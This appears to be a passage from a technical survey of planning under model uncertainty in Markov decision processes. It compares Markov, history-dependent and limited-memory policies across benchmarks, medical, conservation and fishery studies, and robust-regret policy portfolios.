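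An evaluation based on past records can go wrong for the same reason. Zhang and Jiang show that their guarantee can fail when the candidate that predicts observations exactly under every policy describes the hidden states differently from the real system. In their example, a second candidate differs from the first only after one long sequence of actions, which the new policy follows. Records of random actions almost never contain this sequence, so both candidates fit the data equally well, but the new policy's value is 0 under one and 1 under the other.

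A guarantee is still possible if the old policy was Markov and if, in every candidate model, current and later observations give enough evidence about the hidden state. The error bound then includes a term for how much worse the best candidate fits the records than the true system does, so a set of candidates that is only approximately right can still give a useful estimate.

### Requirements for each kind of policy

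| Policy | What to store | What to observe | What to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Markov | One action for each state and date | Current state and date | Table entries, candidate models and weights |
| Randomized Markov | Action probabilities for each state and date | Current state and date | The same, plus the random number generator |
| Belief-based | The belief, the probabilities needed to update it, and an action for each state, date and belief | Every state and action as it occurs | Candidate models, weights, update rule, action rule and accuracy of the records |
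| Tree search | The belief and a simulator for each model | Every state and action as it occurs | Candidate models, weights, simulators, accuracy of the records and number of simulations |
| Full table of histories | One action for each possible history | Every state and action as it occurs | Candidate models, weights, accuracy of the records and more entries than anyone can check individually |

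## What measured comparisons show

The only direct way to measure the gain from using history is to compute both the best Markov policy and the best history-dependent one. Few researchers have done this, because the history-dependent policy is so hard to compute. Steimle did it for very small random problems. Most other studies compare approximate policies or include only one of the two kinds.

### Random problems small enough to solve exactly

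Steimle generated 120 problems, 30 for each horizon from 2 to 5 decision dates. Each problem had 2 states, 2 actions and 2 equally weighted models. Rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the models differed only in their transition probabilities. She found the best Markov policy with an integer program and the best history-dependent policy with backward induction over beliefs.

The gain from using a history-dependent policy instead of a Markov policy averaged less than 0.1% of the history-dependent policy's value and never reached 2%. With five decision dates, backward induction took 89 seconds on average and more than 19 minutes in the slowest case. The integer program took less than a second on average and never more than 10 seconds.

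For larger problems Steimle could not compute the history value, so she used the known-model value as an upper limit on it. She began with 4 states, 4 actions, 4 models and 4 dates, then varied one of these numbers at a time, for a total of 2,800 problems. The known-model value exceeded the Markov value by 0.46% on average and by 5.01% at most. She concluded that using history brings small benefits at best.

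That is a fair reading of these problems, but their design limits how much a policy can gain from using history. With two states, two such models' probabilities for the same transition differ by about 0.27 on average. In the earlier example with actions A and B, identifying the model from a difference of this size took dozens of observations. Here the decision maker sees at most four transitions before the last decision.

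The choice of model also matters little because all the models have the same rewards. With four actions, the highest immediate reward in a state averages 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an action picked at random. A decision maker who ignores the transition probabilities can therefore collect most of the available reward. Problems like the six-state example, where an early clue determines the right action later, are unlikely to come up by chance.

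The choice of method for finding a Markov policy made more difference than letting the policy depend on history could have. Compared with the best Markov policy, solving the average model lost 3.5% on average and 51.9% at worst, which is surprisingly high for problems with identical rewards. Weight-Select-Update (WSU) lost less than 0.01% on average and 1.0% at worst.

Exact Markov policies can now be computed for larger problems. Denton's *Optimization in the Presence of Model Ambiguity in Markov Decision Processes* reports a test on 240 problems with a limit of five minutes each. Branch and bound solved 97.9%, while two methods based on integer programming solved none and left average optimality gaps of 12% to 13%. No exact method for history-dependent policies can handle problems of this size, so direct comparisons are still limited to tiny problems.

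### The heart disease study

Steimle's heart disease study is much closer to a real decision, with 4,099 states, up to 64 actions and 20 yearly decisions. WSU found the compromise plan in about 11 seconds, less time than it took to solve the two models one after the other. The results for women appeared earlier. For men, the gains over no treatment, in QALYs per 1,000 patients, are as follows.

| Plan | If ACC/AHA is right | If Framingham is right | Weighted value |
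|---|---|---|---|
| Best under ACC/AHA | 695.9 | 1,788.9 | 1,242.4 |
| Best under Framingham | 561.5 | 1,880.5 | 1,221.0 |
| Compromise plan | 679.3 | 1,841.4 | 1,260.4 |

Steimle's table lists the Framingham plan's weighted value as 1,211.0, but the weighted average of its two figures is 1,221.0. The compromise plan therefore gains 18 QALYs per 1,000 men over the ACC/AHA plan and 39 over the Framingham plan. For women, the corresponding gains are 3 and 48.

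The plans agree on statins, the most useful drug. All men start them immediately under either source, and all women take them by age 57. The plans for men differ most on calcium channel blockers, which have relatively severe side effects and reduce risk only slightly. The ACC/AHA plan prescribes them in many cases, the Framingham plan in few, and the compromise plan falls in between. The plans for women differ mainly on thiazides, beta blockers and fibrates.

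All the plans in Steimle's study are Markov, so it doesn't measure how much a history-dependent plan would gain. The results give only the upper limits on that gain mentioned earlier, 28 QALYs per 1,000 men and 132 per 1,000 women.

Whether those limits look large depends on the baseline. A woman in the model can expect around 16 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) with or without treatment, so 132 QALYs per 1,000 women is about 0.8% of the total, but 16% of what the compromise plan gains over no treatment. For men, the limit is 0.2% of the total and 2% of the gain from treatment. The percentages for Steimle's random problems use the total as the baseline, which makes any gain look smaller.

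Which plan has the best worst-case guarantee also depends on the baseline. For women, the Framingham plan has the best guarantee in total QALYs, but it leaves them worse off than no treatment if the ACC/AHA model is right. Steimle uses this example to warn about worst-case planning.

Denton also describes a study of when to start statins, with 64 states, 34 decision dates and 30 models. From this and similar work, Denton concludes that planning with several models is useful when they differ substantially, but brings little benefit when they differ only through ordinary statistical error. In many problems where the differences are only statistical error, the average model gives an optimal or nearly optimal policy. History-dependent policies also gain little in such problems if one policy is nearly optimal in every model.

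### Five larger benchmarks

Su and Petrik compared Markov and history-dependent methods on five problems. They computed each policy from one set of models and scored it on another set from the same distribution, so that a policy couldn't score well just by fitting the models used to build it.

| Problem | States | Actions | Models for planning | Models for testing | Periods | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
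| River swim | 20 | 2 | 100 | 700 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Pest control | 51 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Pest control, fewer models | 51 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Inventory | 20 | 11 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 0.95 |
| HIV treatment | 4 | 3 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 0.9 |

River swim is a standard test of exploration in which a swimmer can take a small reward downstream or swim against the current towards a large one. The HIV problem measures the monetary value of a sequence of treatments. The next table gives the average returns on the test models, with HIV in thousands. CADP, WSU and the average model produce Markov policies, while Thompson sampling, QMDP and the tree search POMCP use history.

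| Method | River swim | Pest control | Pest control, fewer models | Inventory | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model known from the start | 210 | −168 | −882 | 332 | 53 |
| CADP | 204 | −361 | −1,067 | 323 | 42 |
| WSU | 203 | −542 | −1,915 | 323 | 42 |
| Average model | 201 | −704 | −2,147 | 323 | 42 |
| Thompson sampling | 167 | −1,761 | −2,857 | 327 | −1 |
| QMDP | 190 | not finished | not finished | not finished | 40 |
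| POMCP | 58 | not finished | not finished | not finished | 30 |

A history-dependent policy can improve on CADP's return by at most the difference between the known-model value and that return. This difference is 6 points on river swim and 9 on inventory, about 3% in each case, and 11,000 on HIV, or 26%. Using history could reduce the loss by at most 53% in the full pest control problem and 17% in the version with fewer models.

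These figures are upper limits on the improvement, not estimates of it. The HIV problem leaves the most room for improvement relative to the return, but the evidence about a patient may arrive too late or be too noisy to use. Su and Petrik also ran this problem with shorter and longer horizons, and the limit was 20% with 5 periods and 27% with 20.

The limit on river swim is 6 points whether a run has 50, 100 or 150 periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run has the same total weight as 10 undiscounted periods. The benchmark therefore can't show a gain that keeps growing with time, like the one in Su and Petrik's four-state example.

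In the pest control problem with fewer models, planning the Markov policy with CADP instead of WSU gained 848 points, while using history could have added at most another 185. CADP took 5.4 minutes and WSU just under one. CADP reached essentially the same return by the third pass whether it started from WSU's policy, the average model's policy or a random one, so local optima don't seem to have been a serious problem here.

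Su and Petrik also tried two gradient methods for Markov policies. One matched WSU's score on all five problems. The other matched CADP's score on the HIV problem but did worse on the rest, scoring −3,676 on the smaller pest control problem.

### Why the history-dependent methods lost

CADP beat every history-dependent method that finished, except Thompson sampling on inventory. The best history-dependent policy is never worse than the best Markov policy, so these losses reflect weaknesses in the methods or in their candidate models. All the methods planned with one set of models and were tested on another, so a belief over the planning models could at best concentrate on one close to the true model.

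The measured run-times overstate how much computation QMDP needs. On river swim, CADP took 17 seconds, POMCP 68 minutes and QMDP almost 12 hours. Neither QMDP nor POMCP finished within the 900-minute limit on inventory or either pest control problem, which CADP solved in 53 seconds, 5 minutes and 70 minutes. But QMDP's planning only requires solving each model separately, which takes about as much work as running WSU, and WSU took 5 seconds on river swim. QMDP was probably slow because it was run with a general-purpose POMDP solver that treated all 2,000 pairs of state and model as hidden, even though the decision maker sees the state.

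QMDP's score on river swim is also too noisy to distinguish from CADP's. With 100 periods, QMDP scored 201 and CADP scored 207. QMDP scored 190 with 50 periods and 183 with 150, while the known-model value was 213 with both 100 and 150 periods. Rewards after period 100 are discounted to almost nothing, so QMDP's 18-point drop between 100 and 150 periods is very unlikely to be real. The standard deviation of QMDP's returns was about 200. If each score came from one run on each of the 700 test models, its standard error would be about 8 points, which is enough to explain these changes.

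On the HIV problem, QMDP scored about 2,000 to 3,000 less than CADP at all three horizons. The difference may be real, but it is small compared with QMDP's standard deviation of 43,000 to 64,000. The lower score still fits QMDP's known failure to account for the value of information.

POMCP's result on river swim is clearer, since 58 against 204 is too large a difference to be noise. A swimmer moving at random rarely gets far against a current, so a search that finishes its simulations with random play would miss the large reward even with a perfect model.

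Thompson sampling was at a disadvantage because Su and Petrik had to adapt it from a method that assumes the decision maker sees rewards but not states. Their version still learns only from rewards. As printed, its update uses the probability of a reward given the action but not the state. If rewards depend mainly on the state, the update can count a high reward as evidence about the model when the reward was high because of the state.

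The sampler's lead on inventory is also weak evidence for history-dependent policies. It scored 327 to CADP's 323 with 50 periods and 350 to 348 with 100, but both scored 350 with 150. With a standard deviation of 58 and one run on each of the 200 test models, the standard error would be about 4 points. Even a real lead would have to come from knowledge carried over from earlier episodes or from a shortfall in CADP, because the sampler follows a single model's policy until the episode ends and so cannot adapt within it.

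None of these tests included a history-dependent policy that was close to optimal. Su and Petrik's results support using CADP instead of the other solvers they tried, but don't show how much a policy could gain by using history. The HIV problem would be a good place to measure that gain because it has only 4 states and its known-model value is well above the returns of all the Markov methods.

### Adding the model to an existing belief

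In some problems, part of the ordinary state is hidden, and every sensible policy already uses a belief about it. Comparing policies on these problems can show what is gained by also learning about the model.

*Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* compares policies in a small example with two hidden states, two actions, two observations, two models and six decision dates. The action that usually keeps the system in its current state under one model usually changes the state under the other. With equal weights on the models and no initial information about the state, the policy that learns about both the state and the model earns 8.95. Policies that assume one of the two models earn 7.95 and 8.46, and a policy based on the average model earns 8.40. Someone who knew which model was correct would earn 9.27.

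The learning policy beats the best of the other three by 5.8% here, and by between 0.2% and 6.1% across nine starting beliefs. These gains are larger than those Steimle found, probably because the models differ in the effects they assign to actions and each observation gives evidence about which model is right. Even for this small problem, the exact calculation took nearly two hours. A method that plans only for a sample of beliefs took less than two minutes, with a small loss of accuracy.

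Li and Denton also apply the method to monitoring prostate cancer. Each year until age 75, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy, which is painful and can miss a cancer that has become high-risk. Four centres give different estimates of how fast the cancer progresses and how accurate the tests are. Each plan's score combines the number of biopsies with the years of delay in detecting high-risk cancer, each with a weight of one half, and lower scores are better. The table averages Li and Denton's figures over the four centres.

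| Plan based on | Average cost | Largest excess over a centre's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 2.63 | 12% |
| San Francisco | 2.60 | 7% |
| Toronto | 3.07 | 40% |
| PRIAS, an international project | 2.74 | 18% |
| All four, with learning | 2.58 | 5% |
| Each centre's own figures | 2.50 | 0% |

The learning plan has a lower cost than any plan borrowed from another centre, and it avoids the serious loss from using Toronto's plan elsewhere. But a doctor could avoid most of that loss by choosing the San Francisco plan, which doesn't involve learning which centre's figures apply. Learning about the model therefore reduces the average cost by at most 0.02, or less than 1%.

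The gain is small even though the evidence is fairly strong. A blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) gives a low reading for 46% of low-risk patients in Toronto but only 8% in San Francisco, so a few readings would distinguish the two centres. But when Toronto's figures are right, the San Francisco plan costs only 2% more than Toronto's plan, so knowing which centre's figures are right is worth little.

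### Endangered birds and other conservation problems

Conservation managers have long recommended adaptive management, which means learning from the results of their own decisions. They often have little data and disagree about which threats matter most. *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) treated such problems as multi-model MDPs, under the name "hidden model MDPs".

The example is the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird in northern Australia. The population's chance of persisting is either low or high. Each year, managers can do nothing, improve fire and grazing management, control feral cats or provide nesting boxes. A year with a high chance of persistence is worth 20 points, and any action other than doing nothing subtracts 5. Four experts each supplied a set of transition probabilities, and the four sets had equal weight.

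Chadès and colleagues simulated a case in which the third expert, who favoured nesting boxes, was right. The belief first moved towards the second expert, who favoured cat control. The managers tried only fire management and cat control in the first six years, then switched mainly to nesting boxes. When the first or fourth expert was right, the managers had trouble telling which. This did little harm, because both experts recommended fire and grazing management.

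In *A Universal 2-state n-action Adaptive Management Solver*, Pascal, Akian and colleagues later measured how far such policies fall short of the known-model value. They also replaced the experts' models with a set designed to cover every possibility. With two states and four actions, there are 16 possible stationary policies. For each policy, they averaged the transition probabilities of all the models in which it is optimal, which gave 16 candidate models. The table shows the average shortfall from the known-model value in 50-year simulations.

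| True model | Belief over the four experts' models | Belief over the 16 designed models |
|---|---|---|
| The third expert's | 28% | 4% |
| Drawn at random | 78% | 20% |

Both plans use history, so the difference comes entirely from their candidate models. The experts' plan did much worse even when one of its candidates was exactly right. An optimal policy for four equally weighted models can do badly under one of them, and this plan tried nesting boxes only as a last resort. In year 50, its yearly reward was still about 30% below that of someone who knew the model, so it had often failed to settle on the right action.

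Having more actions makes learning harder. In randomly generated problems, the shortfall with designed models rose from 3% with two actions to 12% with ten and 18% with a hundred. The shortfall was 36% in a problem with six ways of controlling foxes to protect the long-footed potoroo, a small marsupial. Pascal and colleagues also tested a method that treats every transition probability as unknown. It did about as well as their own method over short horizons, but an hour of computing was only enough to plan five years ahead for the finch and four for the potoroo.

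These figures show how much value is lost by having to learn the model, not how much is gained by using history, because neither study includes the best Markov policy. A learning policy that falls 20% short of the known-model value could be far better than the best Markov policy or only slightly better. For the finch, even a plan of always doing nothing would be a useful comparison, since it saves 5 points a year.

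A more recent mining study, *Adaptive mine planning under geological uncertainty* (2026), has a similar limitation. It compares a plan that changes as evidence about the ground comes in with one fixed at the start. When the geology is very uncertain, the adaptive plan reduces the gap between expected and actual results. It took about 60 CPU-hours to compute, compared with a few minutes for the fixed plan, and according to the study, its advantage should shrink as uncertainty falls. But a fixed plan ignores even the current state, so a Markov policy might also achieve part of this advantage.

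### A fishery where learning made things worse

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) compares policies with and without learning. A simulated manager measures a fish stock each year and sets a catch limit. One version of the manager updates the weights it gives to two candidate models. The other keeps those weights fixed and sets each year's limit from the current stock, so it follows a Markov policy.

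Neither candidate is the true model. The first predicts the stock poorly, but its best policy is almost identical to the true model's. The second predicts the stock well, but its best policy catches too many fish. Both managers begin with a weight of 99% on the first model.

Because the second model's forecasts keep proving accurate, the manager who learns becomes convinced of it and overfishes. The economic value is 58% lower than without learning. With 42 candidate models instead of two, the loss is still 32%. The fish stock is also lower in both cases.

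As in the earlier example of the two preventive drugs, the belief converges on the model that predicts best, even though the other model has the better policy. The first model is badly wrong about how fast the stock grows, but its policy leaves the right number of fish in the water. The manager sees no sign of a problem, because the catches and stock levels under the second model's policy match that model's forecasts.

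The set-up favours the manager who doesn't learn. That manager starts with 99% of the weight on a model whose policy is nearly optimal, which nobody could arrange in practice without already knowing the right policy. With the same weight on the second model, the same manager would have overfished from the first year. Boettiger doesn't claim to know how common the problem is in real fisheries, and recommends considering a broader set of models as the best protection.

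## Policies with a little memory

A Markov policy stores nothing about the past, while a full history-dependent policy may store all of it. Many policies store only part of it, and a few bits can be enough to capture most of the gain from using history.

The general form is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory values called nodes. In each period it picks an action based on its current node, the current state and possibly the date. It then moves to a new node based on the old node, the state and the action. A controller with one node is a Markov policy, and one with two nodes stores a single bit.

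Some simpler designs restrict what the memory can hold:

- A window keeps only the last few states and actions.
- A coarse belief rounds the probabilities of the models to a few values.
- A learn-then-commit policy gathers evidence for a fixed number of periods, then picks a Markov policy and follows it to the end.
- A policy portfolio is a small set of Markov policies with a rule for choosing among them as evidence arrives.

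If the state includes the node and each action includes the choice of the next node, a controller becomes a Markov policy in a larger multi-model MDP. The methods for finding Markov policies then apply, but a method like CADP, which changes the rule for one date at a time, has to start from a policy that already uses its memory. This is because storing useful information in the node raises the value only if later actions depend on the node, and later actions can benefit from the node only if it already carries information.

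### When one bit is enough

In the hub example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, one action leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. If the two models are equally likely and there is no discounting, a Markov policy earns an average of n/2 points over n visits.

A two-node controller can take the first action in one node and the second in the other, and switch nodes whenever it reaches the bad state. It makes at most one mistake, so it earns n points in one model and n − 1 in the other. The average, n − 1/2, equals the history value. With 10 visits, one bit of memory raises the expected total from 5 points to 9.5.

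One bit of memory recovers the whole gain here, because a single transition reveals the model and the decision maker then only needs to remember which of two actions to take.

### When one bit is too little

Suppose that models 1 and 2 are equally likely, and that the decision maker sees three noisy signals, each high with probability 0.7 in model 1 and 0.3 in model 2. The system then moves to the same state whatever the signals were. There the decision maker bets on one of the models and earns 1 point if right.

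A decision maker who remembers all three signals follows the majority and is right with probability 0.784. A Markov policy can do no better than guessing, which is right with probability 0.5. The best policy with one bit of memory is right with probability 0.742.

After two signals, there are three possible beliefs, depending on whether both signals were high, both were low, or they disagreed. One bit can distinguish only two of these cases. One of the best rules records whether both signals were high, then bets on model 1 if they were or if the third signal is high. It differs from the majority rule only after low, low, high, when it bets on the less likely model. A third node would remove this mistake and recover the rest of the gain.

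A window of the last two signals does worse than the one-bit controller, even though it has four possible contents. It earns only 0.7, because the decision maker has to guess when the two signals disagree.

### Memory over 20 attempts

In the earlier example with actions A and B, the success probabilities are likewise 0.7 and 0.3, and the state shows only the last result. The table compares several policies over 20 attempts, with equal weights on the models. Every policy except the Markov one uses the action that its stored evidence favours.

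| Policy | Nodes that are enough | Expected successes | Share of the gain from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Markov policy | 1 | 10.80 | 0% |
| Follow the first result throughout | 2 | 11.52 | 35% |
| Learn from 5 results, then commit | 4 | 12.41 | 77% |
| Coarse belief with 5 values | 5 | 12.58 | 86% |
| Learn from 9 results, then commit | 6 | 12.72 | 92% |
| Full history | 11 | 12.88 | 100% |

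The coarse belief is a running score that rises by 1 when a result favours model 1, falls by 1 when it favours model 2, and stays between −2 and 2. Because of these limits, a few misleading results can always reverse the decision. Over a very long run, the policy's success rate approaches 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a policy that keeps the full score.

Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021), in *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP*, study how much memory this problem needs in the long run. Their controller always sees its last action and result, and has M further memory values, which it uses as a ladder of confidence. It climbs after a success and steps down after a failure, and it switches actions only if it fails on the bottom rung. From the top rung it steps down only rarely. If α is the worse action's chance of success divided by the better one's, the long-run share of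 attempts that use the worse action is

α²ᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + α²ᴹ⁻¹).

With success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this is 30% for M = 1, 7.3% for M = 2 and 0.3% for M = 4. The formula assumes an extremely long run. In a shorter run, a long stay on the top rung of the wrong ladder takes up too much of the time, so the controller should step down more readily.

Geiger and colleagues also find a surprisingly good policy for a decision maker who sees only the last m actions and results. It usually repeats the oldest action in the window, so the same pattern of A's and B's keeps recurring and can record earlier evidence. The share of wrong actions falls exponentially in 2ᵐ, although the proof relies on an unproved conjecture about how such patterns can be ordered. When they trained policies from random starting points, those limited to the window did better than those with unrestricted memory, even though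 unrestricted memory can in principle do more.

### Using the date as memory

A policy that can use the date needs fewer nodes. According to the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), Thomas Cover showed that a rule that can change over time needs only four memory values to tell two hypotheses apart with an error that approaches zero. Koplowitz later reduced this to three and showed that M hypotheses require M + 1 values. For rules that can't use the date, *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Hellman and Cover with finding the best trade-off between error and number of nodes.

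Saving memory this way can take a long time. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, describe a game in which one card is missing from a deck of 52. The player can draw a random card, look at it, return it and reshuffle as often as they like before naming the missing card. A player who remembers every card seen can name the missing one with certainty after about 230 draws on average.

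A player with one bit of memory and the date can watch for each card in turn for 400 draws, use the bit to record whether it has appeared, and name the first card that fails to appear. If every card is equally likely to be missing, this player is wrong less than 1% of the time but needs about 10,600 draws on average.

If the deck instead contains an extra copy of one card, no single draw rules out any possibility, so the player has to compare frequencies. For such cases, Chatterjee and colleagues give a learn-then-commit rule. The decision maker repeats an informative action a fixed number of times, then switches to a policy that suits the more plausible models. The number of repetitions is 2 ln(1/ε)/η², where η is the smallest nonzero difference between the models' transition probabilities and ε is the acceptable chance of error. With η = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, this is 38 trials. The decision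 maker must be able to return to the informative state that many times, which a short horizon may not allow.

Committing can also simplify planning. Chen and colleagues base a planning method on the number of periods needed to identify the model. They show that the method's running time is close to the best possible under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

### Small controllers for many models

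Researchers have recently produced small controllers for problems with thousands of candidate models. Part of the ordinary state is also hidden in these problems, so memory can help even when the model is known.

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that has to cross a small grid without hitting an obstacle, which may be in any of three positions. The robot can't see its own position, only whether the obstacle is in its row, and wind sometimes blows it south. A two-node controller planned for all three obstacle positions has at most about a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle, wherever it is. Two-node controllers planned for just one position hit it at least once on average when it is in one of the others. All these controllers have the same amount of memory, so the improvement comes from planning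 for all three positions.

Their method, RFPG, finds the worst model for the current controller, adjusts the controller to do better in that model, and repeats. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network on the worst models found so far and extract a small controller that imitates it. They can then calculate the controller's worst-case value exactly, which they can't do for the network.

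On a problem with 400 models and up to 262,000 states, Hudák and colleagues' best method produced controllers with about five nodes and an average worst-case score of −87, compared with −2,114 for RFPG. RFPG was so slow on this problem that they had to limit it to one node, so the gap doesn't show how much the extra memory helped. On two problems with far fewer states, RFPG did slightly better.

In another problem, the extracted controller fell further behind the neural network as the network improved. A version without the memory limit kept up, so Hudák and colleagues attribute the gap to the controller having too few nodes.

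Adding memory can also make planning easier. Bovy and colleagues prove this for worst-case problems in which the decision maker observes nothing and can therefore do best by randomly choosing one of a few action sequences at the start. With M models, a controller with M nodes can store which sequence it chose, and planning is NP-complete. With only a fixed fraction of M nodes, planning is as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. The advantage can disappear when the decision maker receives observations, because storing them may use up the nodes.

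### Robust regret and policy portfolios

In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) propose doing the difficult planning in advance. They compute a small set of stationary policies for different parts of the uncertainty set, then choose among them as results come in. They consider infinite-horizon problems with discounting.

They measure a policy by its robust regret, the most it can lose compared with the best policy for the true model. For a policy π,

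Regret(π) = max over u of [V*(u) − V(π, u)],

where u ranges over the possible models, V(π, u) is the value of π in model u, and V*(u) is the best value attainable in that model. For a portfolio Π,

Regret(Π) = max over u of [V*(u) − max over π in Π of V(π, u)].

The second formula uses the best member for each model, as if the decision maker already knew which one that was.

Engelen and colleagues illustrate this with an actuator that has an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1. The operator can set its calibration c to any multiple of 1/8 from 0 to 1, and the actuator succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single setting is c = 1/2. If p is 0 or 1, this setting succeeds with probability 3/4, while setting c to p always succeeds, so the regret is 1/4.

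A portfolio with the settings 0, 1/2 and 1 has a regret of 1/16, because its worst cases are p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, where the nearest setting is 1/4 away. Five evenly spaced settings from 0 to 1 reduce the regret to 1/64. Smaller portfolios can achieve the same regrets. The two settings 1/4 and 3/4 have a regret of 1/16, and the four settings 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 have a regret of 1/64.

With a finite list of models, a portfolio containing the best policy for each model has zero regret. For example, a doctor with both the ACC/AHA plan and the Framingham plan has a zero-regret portfolio but still doesn't know which plan to use.

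### Building a portfolio

Each test problem has two unknown parameters. In one, a controller regulates the temperature, humidity and job queue of a datacenter without knowing how reliable the cooling is or how strongly outside conditions counteract the controller's actions. In the others, a drone flies to a landing pad without knowing the strength of the wind or the chance of suddenly losing altitude. The drone is more exposed to wind on a low route and to sudden drops on a high one.

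Engelen and colleagues divide the range of each parameter into 10 intervals, which gives 100 cells. They find the best policy for the midpoint of each cell and estimate how much each policy could lose in every cell, so each policy has a profile of 100 losses. They then sort the profiles into K groups using K-means, a standard clustering method, and build the portfolio from the policies closest to the centre of each group.

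To test a portfolio, they draw 1,000 random parameter settings and record the largest regret. The table shows averages over three repetitions.

| Problem | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | 5 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone problem | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Medium drone problem | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Large drone problem | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
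| Datacenter | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 0.80 |

For the drone, these are losses in the discounted probability of landing, which is at most 1. The datacenter figures are in penalty points. Construction took between 44 seconds and 46 minutes.

The second policy brings most of the improvement in three of the four problems. The figures for one policy may exaggerate the benefit of adding a second, because K-means picks the single policy with the most typical profile, which is not necessarily the one with the lowest regret. The true regret could also be higher than these figures, because 1,000 random settings may not include the worst one.

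### Choosing a member during use

The regret figures don't include the time it takes to find the best member. To measure this time, Engelen and colleagues treat each policy as an arm of a slot machine. Each trial runs one policy for 100 steps from the starting state and records the total discounted reward. For the next trial, an upper confidence bound (UCB) method selects the policy that could plausibly have the highest average reward. At any point, the method recommends the policy with the highest lower confidence limit.

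In the datacenter problem with ten policies, the rule identified the best one in about half of the tests after 10,000 trials. The loss from using the recommended policy was minimal by then, because the policies it confused with the best one had nearly the same value. But 10,000 trials contain a million decisions, and the results measure only the recommended policy, so they leave out the reward lost during the search.

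In a single short run, this kind of selection gives no benefit. The rule has to run every policy once before it can compare them, which takes ten full runs for a portfolio of ten. A decision maker with only one run has to pick a member and keep it, which amounts to following a Markov policy. In the actuator example, an operator with one attempt and the settings 0, 1/2 and 1 should still choose 1/2, which keeps the worst-case regret at 1/4. Choosing 0 could lead to a regret of 1.

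A rule that learned from transitions as well as total rewards could choose much sooner. In the datacenter, about half the steps depend on whether the cooling works as intended, and the next state usually shows whether it did. Fifty such observations would give an estimate of its reliability with a standard error of about 0.065, while the possible values range from 0.5 to 0.9. That could be enough to rule out some members within one run, but the UCB rule doesn't use this evidence.

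### Why regret is hard to certify

If the list of models is finite, an analyst can find a portfolio's regret by evaluating every member in every model. Engelen and colleagues allow infinitely many models, and checking only the extreme ones isn't enough. In one of their examples, an unknown probability x can be anything from 0 to 1, and one policy's advantage over another is

x(1 − x)/(4 − x).

The advantage is zero at both extremes but reaches about 0.072 near x = 0.54.

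Even under rectangular uncertainty, checking whether a single policy's regret stays below a given limit is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Checking a portfolio of policies is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real values of its variables, even if the uncertainty is rectangular, the policies are deterministic and the system never returns to an earlier state. Rectangularity normally lets an analyst treat each state separately, but with a portfolio the analyst also has to work out which policy is best in each model, which depends on all the uncertain probabilities together.

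When uncertainty is linked across states, finding the best portfolio of a given size is as hard as deciding whether some choice of real numbers makes a polynomial condition hold for all values of the other variables. The exact difficulty under rectangular uncertainty is unknown, but the problem is hard even for a portfolio of one policy. All these problems are in PSPACE, so none is harder in the worst case than finding the best history-dependent policy for a multi-model MDP.
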